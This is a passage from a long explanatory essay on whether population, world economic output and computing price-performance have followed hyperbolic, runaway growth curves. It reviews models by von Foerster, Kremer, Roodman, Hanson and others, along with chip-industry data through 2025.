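where T and C are constants. The first term alone would give exponential growth and the second alone would give a hyperbola. While there are few people, the first term is larger. The second overtakes it at 390 million people, which the fitted curve reaches in 1191. Around 1700 the growth changes again, to a similar curve with an N² term about four times as large, and soon becomes very nearly hyperbolic.

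The curve that fits the data since 1700 reaches infinity in 2030, close to von Foerster's date, but the curve that fits the earlier data doesn't reach it until 3130. Von Foerster and his colleagues had written that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years, and Charlemagne to within 300. With the estimates Yakovenko uses, both would have been wrong by about 1,100 years. A hyperbola therefore describes growth reasonably well for about 260 years, from 1700 to the 1960s. For the thousands of years before that, the figures are too rough to show much more than slow growth that probably sped up.

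Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to fossil fuels, which would make coal a new reservoir of the kind Garrett's model requires. His evidence is that carbon dioxide in the air rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. But more people burn more fuel, so the two would rise together even if fuel had done little to speed up population growth.

Even the modern part of the curve doesn't determine the date of its singularity very well. Yakovenko (2024) put it in 2026 in the abstract of a talk, *The Mathematics of Population Growth*, but later revised the fit. *End of the world in 2026?*, which redraws the 1960 curve with newer data, finds that a singularity around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the power in the formula rises from 0.99 to 1.17.

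### Why growth stopped speeding up

In Kremer's table, population growth is fastest in the 1960s, at 2.0% a year. It is now about 0.9%, according to the curve that Zaccone and colleagues fitted to United Nations projections. Wars and epidemics had interrupted the acceleration before, but it had always resumed. This time growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, a possibility that Cohen says von Foerster didn't allow for.

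Death rates fall first, while families are still large, so the population grows quickly. Later, birth rates fall too and growth slows. Demographers call this change the demographic transition.

Kremer can produce this pattern by making his model more realistic. In the simple version, population adjusts at once to any improvement in technology, which keeps everyone at subsistence. Real populations take time to grow, so as technological progress speeds up, output begins to rise faster than population, and income per person goes up. A little extra income helps poor families raise more children, but Kremer assumes that beyond some level, richer parents have fewer, as studies of family size suggest. Population growth therefore speeds up for a long time before slowing down.

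In this account, the acceleration causes its own end. The wildebeest of the Serengeti stopped increasing when there wasn't enough food for more of them, but human population growth began to slow while income per person was rising. The feedback broke because higher output no longer led people to have more children, though more people may still have more ideas.

Rising income may not fully explain the fall in fertility. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026) is a Chinese news report on a paper by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author that covers more than 200 countries and territories. The paper found that fertility has recently been falling in poorer countries and among people with less education, groups that used to have larger families. Fertility was still trending downward in 219 places, and none showed clear signs of settling at a new level. If families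 shrink before people become rich, something besides income must be lowering fertility, but in either case more output doesn't bring more births.

### When the population will peak

The latest United Nations projections, from 2024, show the world population rising from 8.2 billion that year to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falling to 10.2 billion by 2100 (Scoop, *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century*, 2024). The head of the UN's population division put the chance of a peak before the end of the century at about 80% (Los Angeles Times, *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*, 2024).

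Fernández-Villaverde and his co-author expect a much earlier and lower peak, of 9.0 billion in 2056. They estimate that women worldwide were having about 2.2 children each in 2026, or fewer, which is close to the replacement level, where each generation is as large as the last. Von Foerster's peoplo-stat was meant to bring about roughly this family size, but fertility fell that far without one. The population can keep growing for decades after fertility drops below replacement, because so many people are young and have yet to have children.

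Yakovenko predicts the earliest peak, 8.23 billion in 2030. This already looks wrong, because his own figure for 2023 is 8.06 billion, and a population growing 0.9% a year from there would have passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. He also predicts a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062, but this comes from choosing a formula whose curve is nearly symmetric around its peak. The prediction uses no data on births, deaths or ages.

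### A cancelled singularity

The hyperbola would have failed even if everyone had gone on having large families, because children take time to grow up. Suppose every couple raises four children, who become parents at 25. The population then doubles about every 25 years, or grows by 2.8% a year. The growth rate in von Foerster's formula passes that in 1991. With eight surviving children per couple, the population could grow by 5.7% a year, but the formula's rate passes that in 2009 and reaches 14% in 2020. A feedback loop's generation time is the time it takes to go round once, and for population it can't be much shorter than a human childhood. With unlimited food and no change in family size, growth would have settled at a high but constant rate, with no singularity.

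Yakovenko also thinks human biology stopped the acceleration because, he argues, population growth can't keep speeding up once its timescale has shrunk to the length of a human life. But his fitted curve grows fastest in 1998, at about 1.6% a year, whereas the actual growth rate peaked three decades earlier, at a higher level. A limit on speed would also explain only why growth stopped accelerating, while smaller families explain both that and why growth has slowed by more than half since then.

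The slowdown in population growth may also have affected technology and output. For most of history, an economy that produced more food ended up with more people, and therefore more inventors. If technology and output depended on the number of inventors, then population, technology and output were accelerating together toward a singularity in the early twenty-first century. On this reading, the demographic transition prevented it. Money could still buy tractors to replace farm workers, but tractors could not replace inventors.

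"Cancelled" is a little too strong, because the limit on how fast people can multiply had already ruled out a singularity in population. The number of inventors can also grow without population growth, if a larger share of people train as researchers. The chip industry did this when it increased the number of researchers working on doubling chip density more than 18-fold. But that share can't rise above 100%, so raising it can replace population growth only for a time. AI systems that do research could be another substitute, if money spent on them bought new inventors directly.

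On the cancelled-singularity reading, output had also been accelerating along with population, and it stopped accelerating for the same reason. We can't tell from the population figures whether this is right, because income per person was rising too, and output could have kept accelerating after population growth slowed.

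## World output: one accelerating curve or a few separate jumps

For most of history, population was a fair measure of what people could do, because better farming led to more people rather than richer ones. In the past two centuries, output has grown faster than population, so a population curve misses much of the change. Some analysts turned to gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, to find out whether growth kept accelerating after family sizes fell. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) was the first paper to analyze GWP over hundreds of thousands of years.

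### Output, investment and ideas

Kremer's loop depended on extra food leading to more people, but higher output can also feed back into growth through investment. An economy invests part of its output in machines, education and research. Research produces ideas that let the same workers and machines produce more.

David Roodman worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. His plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), describes an imaginary economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output a year. Over a generation, investment adds one unit to each. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. In the next generation, investment adds four units to every input, tripling each from two to six and raising output ninefold, to 36. If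 technology had stayed at one unit, output would only have doubled each generation, which is ordinary exponential growth.

Standard growth theory does not predict this explosion. In Robert Solow's 1950s model, technology and the labour force grow at fixed rates, regardless of what happens in the economy, and output settles into steady growth. Roodman objects that this assumes the steady growth that a theory ought to explain. When he allows output to be invested in every input, including technology, steady growth almost never happens. Under a broad range of plausible assumptions the economy explodes, though it can also decay if it starts too small.

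### Roodman's smooth curve

Roodman's data begin in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and end with $73.6 trillion in 2019. Before 1500 he had world income estimates for only AD 1 and AD 1000, plus an assumed subsistence income for 10,000 BC. He filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population, so his income per person dips between 1300 and 1400, although historians think Europeans grew richer after the Black Death. The early output figures therefore largely restate Kremer's population figures and share their weaknesses.

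He plots the series in three ways. On ordinary axes it is nearly flat for most of its length and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic vertical axis it still bends upward. The third chart also uses a logarithmic scale for time, measured in years before 2047 and running from 10,000 down to ten. A hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2047 is a straight line on these axes, and the data follow it closely. The agricultural and industrial revolutions appear only as small deviations from the line. Extended forward, the line reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046.

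The chart is less convincing than it looks. Its logarithmic vertical axis covers a 46,000-fold increase, so output could be twice what the line predicts and appear only about 6% of the chart's height above it.

A line also leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, whose effects carry forward. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. In his technical paper, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, builds such shocks into the equation. In simplified form it is

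growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shocks

Y is GWP, s sets the pace, and δ allows for losses such as worn-out machines and forgotten skills. B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of output. It equals r − 1 in the basic growth equation, so any B above zero means runaway growth. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which puts r at about 1.55. At that value, the growth rate doubles each time output multiplies by about 3.5. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found a stronger effect in DeLong's data. Growth rates there rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, which would make r about 2.

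Roodman then simulated alternative histories from 10,000 BC. In a set of twenty, output exploded by 3000 BC in one history and still hadn't by AD 5000 in others. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of a larger set of 10,000. This is a good fit, but the test isn't very demanding because the simulated histories vary so widely.

Starting from 2019, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median explosion date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. This range accounts for uncertainty about the constants in the equation, but not for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong. Depending on which years are included, the median can fall anywhere from 2041 to 2073. New data also change the median, which is 2031 with a series that stops in 2000 and 2047 with nineteen more years of data.

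Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He points out that inventions take time to spread, that people adapt as circumstances change, and that production uses up energy and materials. When he added natural resources that the economy depletes to his model, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He takes the singularity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard theory suggests.

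### Where the curve misses

Roodman also checked whether his model could have predicted each stage of growth from the stages before. For example, he fitted it to the data up to 1700 and simulated many paths from there to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was $741 billion, at the 95th percentile of those paths. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though each new fit included the earlier fast growth. The four figures since 1990 all fell at low percentiles. If the model were correct, the percentiles would scatter evenly between 0 and 100, without runs of high or low values.

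The mismatch is easier to see in growth rates. For each period, the table compares average growth in Roodman's data with the rate his preferred equation gives without the shocks, based on the economy's size at the start of the period.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth rate from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| AD 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.16% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
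| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 1960–1970 | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 6.0% |

The curve gets the size of the economy about right because output grew faster than the curve predicted for a long stretch and then slower for decades, so the errors roughly offset each other. Von Foerster's population formula went wrong in much the same way. The world's population was still above the formula's prediction long after the population growth rate had begun to fall.

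Output growth, like population growth, peaked in the 1960s. World output took about 15 years to double between 1950 and 1965, then 18 years to double again by 1983 and 21 years to double again by 2004. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling would have taken less time than the last. *1960*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, plots doubling times over history and finds that they fell along a nearly straight line until around 1960. Had they stayed on that line, they would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century.

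For 2019, the equation gives a growth rate of about 7%, but world output grew by 2.9%. Apart from the pandemic slump of 2020 and the rebound in 2021, growth stayed fairly close to 3% a year through 2025. Starting from the actual 2019 growth rate, with B still at 0.55, would move the singularity to about 2081. That date assumes growth begins accelerating again immediately, although it has not accelerated for half a century.

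The model fits income per person even worse. When Roodman applied it to that series, the median simulated history exploded by about 6600 BC. A single smooth equation does not easily produce thousands of years of nearly flat incomes followed by a sudden rise.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hardly anyone disputes that growth has been far faster since the industrial revolution than under farming or foraging. *A note on historical economic growth* describes two possible explanations: continuous acceleration, or the arrival of a fundamentally new way of growing. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, models the new ways of growing as a sequence of "modes".

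Within each mode, output grows exponentially. A new mode begins as a small, fast-growing part of the economy and barely affects the total. Once it has outgrown everything else, the whole economy grows at its pace. Hanson suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. He points to scientific journals as a possible early trace of the industrial mode. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output still took about a century to double.

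Hanson fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output going back to 2 million BC. He added several exponentials together and adjusted their starting sizes and doubling times to minimize the errors on a logarithmic scale. A sum of four exponentials gave an average error of 1.8%. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

One of the four exponentials, with a doubling time of 58 years, didn't correspond to any recognisable era. It seemed to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. Hanson therefore tried another way of combining two modes of size x and y:

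(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the plain sum. The larger a is, the more abrupt the switch between modes. With this formula, three exponentials were enough.

| Mode | Doubling time with four exponentials | Doubling time with three exponentials | Start of dominance with three exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4856 BC |
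| Unidentified | 58 years | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The switch to farming was abrupt (a = 2.4), which makes sense if farmers and foragers competed for the same land. The switch to industry was very gradual (a = 0.094). Hanson suggests that industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better tools to farms.

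The comparison with a hyperbola isn't quite fair, because four exponentials have eight adjustable constants and a simple hyperbola has two or three. The exponentials should fit more closely whatever the true pattern is. Hanson also used DeLong's preferred series, which makes growth between 1800 and 2000 four times as large to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman left that adjustment out, partly because goods had been improving before 1800 too. The adjustment makes Hanson's industrial doubling times look short compared with Roodman's data.

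Hanson tested his models by using only data up to 1900 to predict the growth in output by 2000. The four-exponential version predicted a 35-fold increase, and the three-exponential version, which he preferred, predicted a 22-fold increase. DeLong's series shows a 37-fold increase.

The preferred version has also predicted later growth poorly. It implied that the change to industry was still under way and that growth would climb towards a doubling of output every six years, or about 12% a year. Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* repeated this expectation in 2004. In Roodman's data, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

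### Steady acceleration or another jump

If Roodman's curve is right, growth should usually speed up a little as the economy gets bigger. An economy growing 3% a year should be growing 6% a year by the time its output is three and a half times as large. If history is instead a sequence of modes, growth can stay roughly constant for generations and then jump. The past fifty years fit an established industrial mode better than steady acceleration, though even that doesn't explain why growth is slower than it was in the 1960s.

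A long period of steady growth offers limited reassurance that no jump is coming, because a new growth mode would be nearly invisible until it was large. Hanson describes a jump that first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6% of its previous value. The year before, the effect is under 0.4%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

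In this example, output doubles every 2.3 weeks. Hanson gets such numbers by assuming that the next jump will resemble earlier ones. His three-exponential version gives new doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and the four-exponential version gives times from about two and a half weeks to four years. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson writes "days, not years" and calls the evidence weak. The timing is even less certain. One way of counting puts the next jump around 2070, but another puts it in 1976 or 1996. Hanson has few cases to average, only two earlier transitions in human output and a comparison with the growth of animal brains.

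Roodman also has a theoretical objection to a sum of exponentials, which literally implies that every economic revolution was already growing two million years ago but took a long time to show. Hanson's idea of a minimum size avoids this, but his equations don't include it. Roodman adds that if each mode is much faster than the last and ends after a similar number of doublings, the jumps come closer and closer together. If this pattern continued without limit, it too would lead to a singularity, in steps.

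### Was the industrial revolution a break?

Garfinkel thinks the industrial revolution may have been a one-off transition. The case for a smooth curve depends on growth having sped up long before then, and he doesn't think the data can show that it did. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel also modeled the population growth rate as proportional to a power of population, using only figures up to 1700, and found a power between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. A power of zero would mean exponential growth, so the result is compatible with no acceleration before the industrial revolution. He gives it little weight because he trusts the data so little.

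Roodman replied that parts of the essay reject only the strictest hypothesis, in which the growth rate is proportional to size (B = 1), whereas any B above zero leads to a singularity. Garfinkel agreed the criticism was fair.

His alternative starts from how farming economies differed from modern ones. They depended on plants and muscles for most of their energy, goods and news moved at the speed of wind or animals, and organised research hardly existed. Removing such obstacles could raise growth to a higher level without making it accelerate forever. Garfinkel cites the historian Robert Allen's account of England, where a trade boom raised wages and coal was unusually cheap, so it paid to invent machines that burned coal to save labour. New crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, probably also gave the world's population a one-time boost after 1500.

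In the discussion below the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration. He argued that discarding the unreliable figures for AD 1 to 1500 removes some evidence for it, but also some of the main evidence against it, since growth in that period was slower than a smooth curve would imply. After 1500, where the data are better, the growth rate rose over several centuries, and three exponentials fit that rise badly. He also thought the many differences between farming and industrial economies made a sudden break less likely, unless something caused all those changes together.

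Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would look gradual in world data, especially because it reached different countries at different times. The changes could also have triggered one another, as in Allen's account, though he admits that such explanations are never entirely satisfying.

The nineteenth century looks like a break of some kind in the growth of world output. Roodman designed his model partly to test whether the great revolutions could be noise around a smooth trend, and he concluded that the industrial revolution could not. He also accepted that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic". Garfinkel thinks that anyone convinced by the episodic view should still put the odds of at least one more jump above 50%, given the two already in the record.

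### Why growth levelled off

World growth combines progress in the richest countries with catch-up by poorer ones, and the catch-up must eventually end. Growth in the richest countries has shown little sign of accelerating for more than a century. Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820.

In Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, Tom Davidson favours a family of models that can explain both the earlier acceleration and the steady growth since. In these models ideas get harder to find, so technology can keep improving at a constant rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing. Growth sped up as long as extra output led to more people, and so more inventors. From about 1880, as families in the leading economies got smaller, extra output no longer led to more people, but the number of researchers still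 grew roughly exponentially, and so did technology.

Roodman points out that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, but growth in income per person did not fall similarly. This is a reason to doubt that population explains the steadiness. Davidson's explanation could still hold if a rising share of people went into research, but then the steady growth of the past century was partly temporary. These models predict that growth will gradually slow as the world's population levels off.

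Coefficient Giving reports that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute for labour very effectively, for instance through advanced AI. If machines could replace workers, including researchers, output could buy more of what produces output and ideas without waiting for the population to grow. Roodman's curve can't be used to predict when that will happen, because he fitted it to a history in which the extra inventors had to be people.

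## The price and speed of computation

Two feedback loops might speed up computing without anyone having more children. In the first, computers help engineers design better computers. Software places and connects the transistors on a new chip, and a faster machine lets engineers test more layouts in the same time.

The second loop is between chip sales and investment in better chips. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, trace it back to machines so expensive that only a few buyers, such as the armed forces, could justify them. Those buyers paid for better and cheaper chips, which more industries could then use, and the larger market paid for the next round of research and factories. Designs that could serve many buyers helped. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a chip that would only run a calculator. Intel instead built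 a programmable processor, the 4004, which could do other jobs with different software.

Other technologies could have developed in the same way but did not. In the early twentieth century, Hamilton-Beach sold an $11.50 electric motor that a household could attach to several appliances. If sales had paid for fast enough improvement, manufacturers might have used one design in everything from fans to blenders. But powerful motors stayed expensive, so manufacturers built a different motor for each job.

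### Transistors, speed and price

In 1965 Moore observed that the number of components on a chip had roughly doubled every year since 1959, and he predicted that it would keep doubling yearly for ten years, from about 64 to about 65,000. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. The eighteen-month version of Moore's law that many people quote comes from his Intel colleague David House, who was describing speed.

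For about thirty years, smaller transistors also made chips faster. A smaller transistor uses less power, so engineers could pack more of them into the same area and switch them faster without overheating the chip. This relationship, known as Dennard scaling, stopped holding around 2004. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, rose from about 5 million in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000, then leveled off at around 3.5 billion. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. More cores help only if a job can be split up. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it run more than ten times as fast.

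Buyers care most about price-performance, the computation they get per inflation-adjusted dollar. Speed and price-performance don't have to follow the number of transistors. The economist Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, calculates that computer power grew 18% a year faster from 1982 to 2001 than Moore's law would imply. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that processor performance has improved more slowly than Moore's law throughout the period since about 2000.

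### From pencil and paper to the personal computer

Nordhaus's unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. He collected data on 253 devices, up to the computers of 2006. By then, computing had improved on manual calculation by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the measure. Raw speed rose about 2 trillion times, and computation per dollar about 7 trillion times. The computation that an hour's wages could buy rose about 73 trillion times, because wages grew faster than prices.

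An index covering such a long period has to combine different tests. Nordhaus used addition speed for the earliest machines and sets of benchmark programs for the latest. (Two of the programs in one recent set lay out circuits, so the index partly measures how well computers help to design computers.) To check that errors had not built up where the tests were joined, a colleague had a Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person at this arithmetic, compared with 410 billion on the index.

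Nearly all of the improvement came after 1940. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that its adding machine made a clerk six times as fast, and the best machines before the Second World War were ten to a hundred times as fast as manual calculation. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four rounds out of five. Estimates for the early machines can differ by a factor of three, which is tiny compared with the overall improvement by a factor of trillions.

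Nordhaus's statistical test puts the break in the trend at 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. The table gives the doubling times implied by his rates for the later periods.

| Period | Doubling time of computation per dollar |
|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

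The doubling times in the column lengthened for forty years and then dropped suddenly. If growth had been runaway throughout, they would have kept getting shorter. Only the accelerations around 1945 and 1985 are statistically clear, and Nordhaus could not explain the slow period between them.

Events outside the two loops probably contributed a lot to the first acceleration. ENIAC, an early electronic computer completed in 1946, mainly calculated artillery tables, which the army needed whether or not computation was getting cheaper.

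### Six series that beat the exponential

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether progress in computing is exponential. They used six data series that Koh and Magee compiled in 2006, two each for storing, transmitting and calculating with information. One series in each pair measures performance, such as millions of instructions per second, and the other measures performance relative to cost. Five of the six begin in the nineteenth century, when storage meant punched cards and the fastest calculators were mechanical.

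Nagy and colleagues kept only the records, the data points that beat all earlier ones. Any list of old machines has gaps, but they matter less with this method because it needs only the best machine of each period. The drawback is that the best machine may be far ahead of the ones most people buy.

Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to each series on a logarithmic scale, which assumes exponential growth. Nagy and colleagues found that the points curved away from these lines and that errors close together in time were related. They therefore allowed for related errors and fitted a more flexible curve:

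y = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the starting level and the pace. As λ (lambda) approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. Growth is slower than exponential when λ is positive and faster when λ is negative. Differentiating the formula gives dy/dt = βy^(1−λ), which is the basic growth equation with r = 1 − λ. When λ is negative, r is above 1 and the curve is a hyperbola.

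The estimate of λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the plain exponential for each one.

When λ is negative, the doubling time falls by the same amount each year, 0.69 times the size of λ, until it reaches zero at the singularity. In an invented series with a λ of −0.1, a doubling time of 8 years in 1900 would fall to 4.5 years in 1950 and just over one year in 2000, with a singularity in 2015. For the real series, Nagy and colleagues considered the singularity dates much too uncertain to be meaningful.

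They also tried two other curves that grow faster than a single exponential. One joins two exponentials at a date fitted to the data. The other, which Kurzweil had proposed, is a double exponential, where the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

| Curve | What happens to the doubling time | Singularity? | Adjustable constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Stays the same | No | 4 |
| Hyperbola | Falls in a straight line to zero | Yes | 5 |
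| Two joined exponentials | Changes once | No | 6 |
| Double exponential | Falls by a constant percentage each year | No | 5 |

Nagy and colleagues compared the curves using a score that penalises extra constants. A curve made of two joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the hyperbola scored better than the double exponential in four. But the differences were too small to rank the three curves, even though their forecasts diverge widely.

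The dispute over whether world output followed one accelerating curve or made a few separate jumps also applies to computing. The computer scientist Jim Gray, in *What Next?* (1999), described computing's progress as separate stages. Performance for the price doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960, and every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985. A series with one sharp break like this would fail a test for a constant growth rate, but so would a series that accelerated throughout, so the test can't distinguish between them.

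Nordhaus's data look more like separate stages, but they can't settle the matter because they aren't independent of Koh and Magee's. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports that both datasets draw heavily on figures from Moravec.

Even truly hyperbolic growth would not prove that advances in computing cause further advances. In an appendix, Nagy and colleagues derive their curve from a model with no feedback, in which better computers do not help produce the next ones. In this model, an innovation arrives only when the last of its many requirements is complete. They assume that its cost falls as it becomes more likely that all the requirements are complete. If there is a latest possible date for completing them, the cost falls to zero on that date and performance per dollar goes to infinity. The growth rate rises before then.

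### Slower progress after 2005

If growth followed a hyperbola or a double exponential, doubling times should have kept shrinking after 2011. At first, one measure seemed to fit this pattern. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, 2014) extended Koh and Magee's figures for instructions per second per dollar. AI Impacts calculates from the extended data that price-performance rose tenfold about every five years from 1940 to 2014, but about every four years from 2000.

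Other parts of the computer were already improving more slowly. The capacity of memory chips had quadrupled every three years for two decades, but it only doubled between 2006 and 2010. Hard disks had become cheaper at a steady rate for about thirty years until October 2011, when floods in Thailand destroyed some of the factories. Prices rose for a while and then stayed fairly flat.

Coyle and Hampton matched processor prices to scores on benchmarks based on real applications, and found a much sharper slowdown. The table converts their rates from powers of ten into doubling times. The figures for AI chips come from Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, which tracks the chips sold each quarter.

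| Hardware | Period | Doubling time of price-performance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 2000–2005 | 1.5 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| Processors | 2005–2015 | 3.4 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| Processors | 2015–2022 | 21 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| Graphics chips | 2006–2015 | 2.1 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| Graphics chips | 2015–2022 | 3.7 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |

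The 21-year figure is an average over four benchmarks, and on one of them computation became more expensive after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and the chip shortages of the pandemic may have pushed prices up. Without that benchmark, the average is about 7.7 years, which is still far slower than before. Their abstract dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s, but in their tables the yearly improvement in processors had already fallen by more than half after 2005.

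AI chips have improved faster, with performance per dollar growing by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI still gave that rate in November 2026. Most of the gain came as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year. Three years of data with one large jump are weak evidence of a trend on their own, but a longer comparison gives about the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016.

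These trends don't look like hyperbolic growth, in which doubling times shrink. A long-run fit in the LessWrong post *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* implies that price-performance should now double every 0.93 years. But the shortest doubling time in Epoch AI's range for AI chips is 1.4 years, which is longer than Nordhaus's figures for ordinary computers in the 1990s.

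The comparison is rough because Nordhaus priced whole computers, while Epoch AI priced chips alone and took their peak performance from specification sheets. Prices also include the seller's profit. One of Google's AI chips, priced at what Google pays to have it made, delivers more than twice as much computation per dollar as the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025. The technology may therefore have improved faster than the amount of computation a dollar buys, with Nvidia keeping some of the gain as profit.

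The LessWrong post explains the gap with a chain of S-curves, in which a new technology takes over as each old one levels off. A short record covers only one curve, so it can show a slowdown even while the long-run trend continues. Kurzweil gives a similar account of the past century. Some of the history supports this explanation. When clock speeds stopped rising, engineers switched to multiple cores, and when improvement in ordinary processors slowed, AI developers moved to graphics chips.

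A chain of similar S-curves adds up to an ordinary exponential. The trend accelerates only if each new curve is steeper than the last or arrives sooner. The price-performance of graphics chips doubled more slowly from 2006 to 2015 than that of ordinary processors did from 2000 to 2005, and today's AI chips are improving at about the pace of those earlier processors. The chain has continued, but so far this century it hasn't sped up. Anyone can also explain away a slow decade by saying that the next curve is about to begin, so the theory isn't very informative unless it predicts when that will happen.

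### Who pays for the next factory?

When the price of computation halves, the chip industry's revenue rises only if people buy more than twice as much of it. People seem to have done so for decades, as computers spread from laboratories to offices and homes. Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and factories over about a decade, according to Thompson and Spanuth.

Each new chip factory also costs more than the last. Nagy and colleagues quote an estimate that the cost doubles every three years. Thompson and Spanuth put it at about $7 billion in 2018, plus roughly as much again to design a new generation of chips and get it into production. Sales of personal computers grew by only about 9% a year from 2000 to 2010, enough to double every eight years. Fewer companies could keep up as a result. Of the 25 manufacturers making the most advanced chips around 2000, only three remained by 2018.

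Thompson and Spanuth warn that this loop can also run backwards. If chips improve more slowly, people have less reason to replace their computers, which leaves less money for the next improvement. Some buyers then switch to specialised chips, which shrinks the market for general-purpose processors further. In 2018 they expected computing to split into a fast lane and a slow lane. The later figures for processors and AI chips fit that forecast well.

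The boom in AI chips offers a partial test of whether cheaper chips attract more buyers. Epoch AI's estimates add up to spending of about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023, $27 billion in the second quarter of 2024 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, all in 2025 dollars. Cheaper chips can't explain the sevenfold rise in the first fifteen months, because performance per dollar barely changed in that time. The likelier cause is that AI systems had become more useful, partly through better algorithms.

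The other half of the loop may still have worked, because all that money could have helped pay for later generations of chips. But Nvidia must have begun designing the Blackwell chips that sold in late 2024 before most of it arrived. It is too early to say how much the boom has sped up chip design. (The total amount of computing capacity has grown much faster than price-performance, because buyers are also spending more.)

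### What 18 times as many researchers means for r

Bloom and colleagues' figures make it possible to estimate the returns exponent for chips. To measure research effort, they took the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the wages of graduates. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. It rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or by 6.8% a year, while chip density grew by 35% a year. (That is a continuously compounded rate, equivalent to 41% a year with yearly compounding.)

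Bloom and colleagues describe the relationship with an equation that can be written as

dA/dt = αSA^(1−β)

A is chip density, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly further percentage gains become harder. For density to grow at a steady rate, research effort must grow β times as fast as density. Dividing the growth rate of research effort, 6.8%, by that of density, 35%, gives a β of about 0.2. If research effort stays constant, the equation becomes the basic growth equation with r = 1 − β, or about 0.8.

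Growth in chip density is therefore self-reinforcing but not runaway. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, chips would have become about 1,000 times as dense by 2014, instead of about 3 million times. By then, density would have been doubling every eight years instead of every two.

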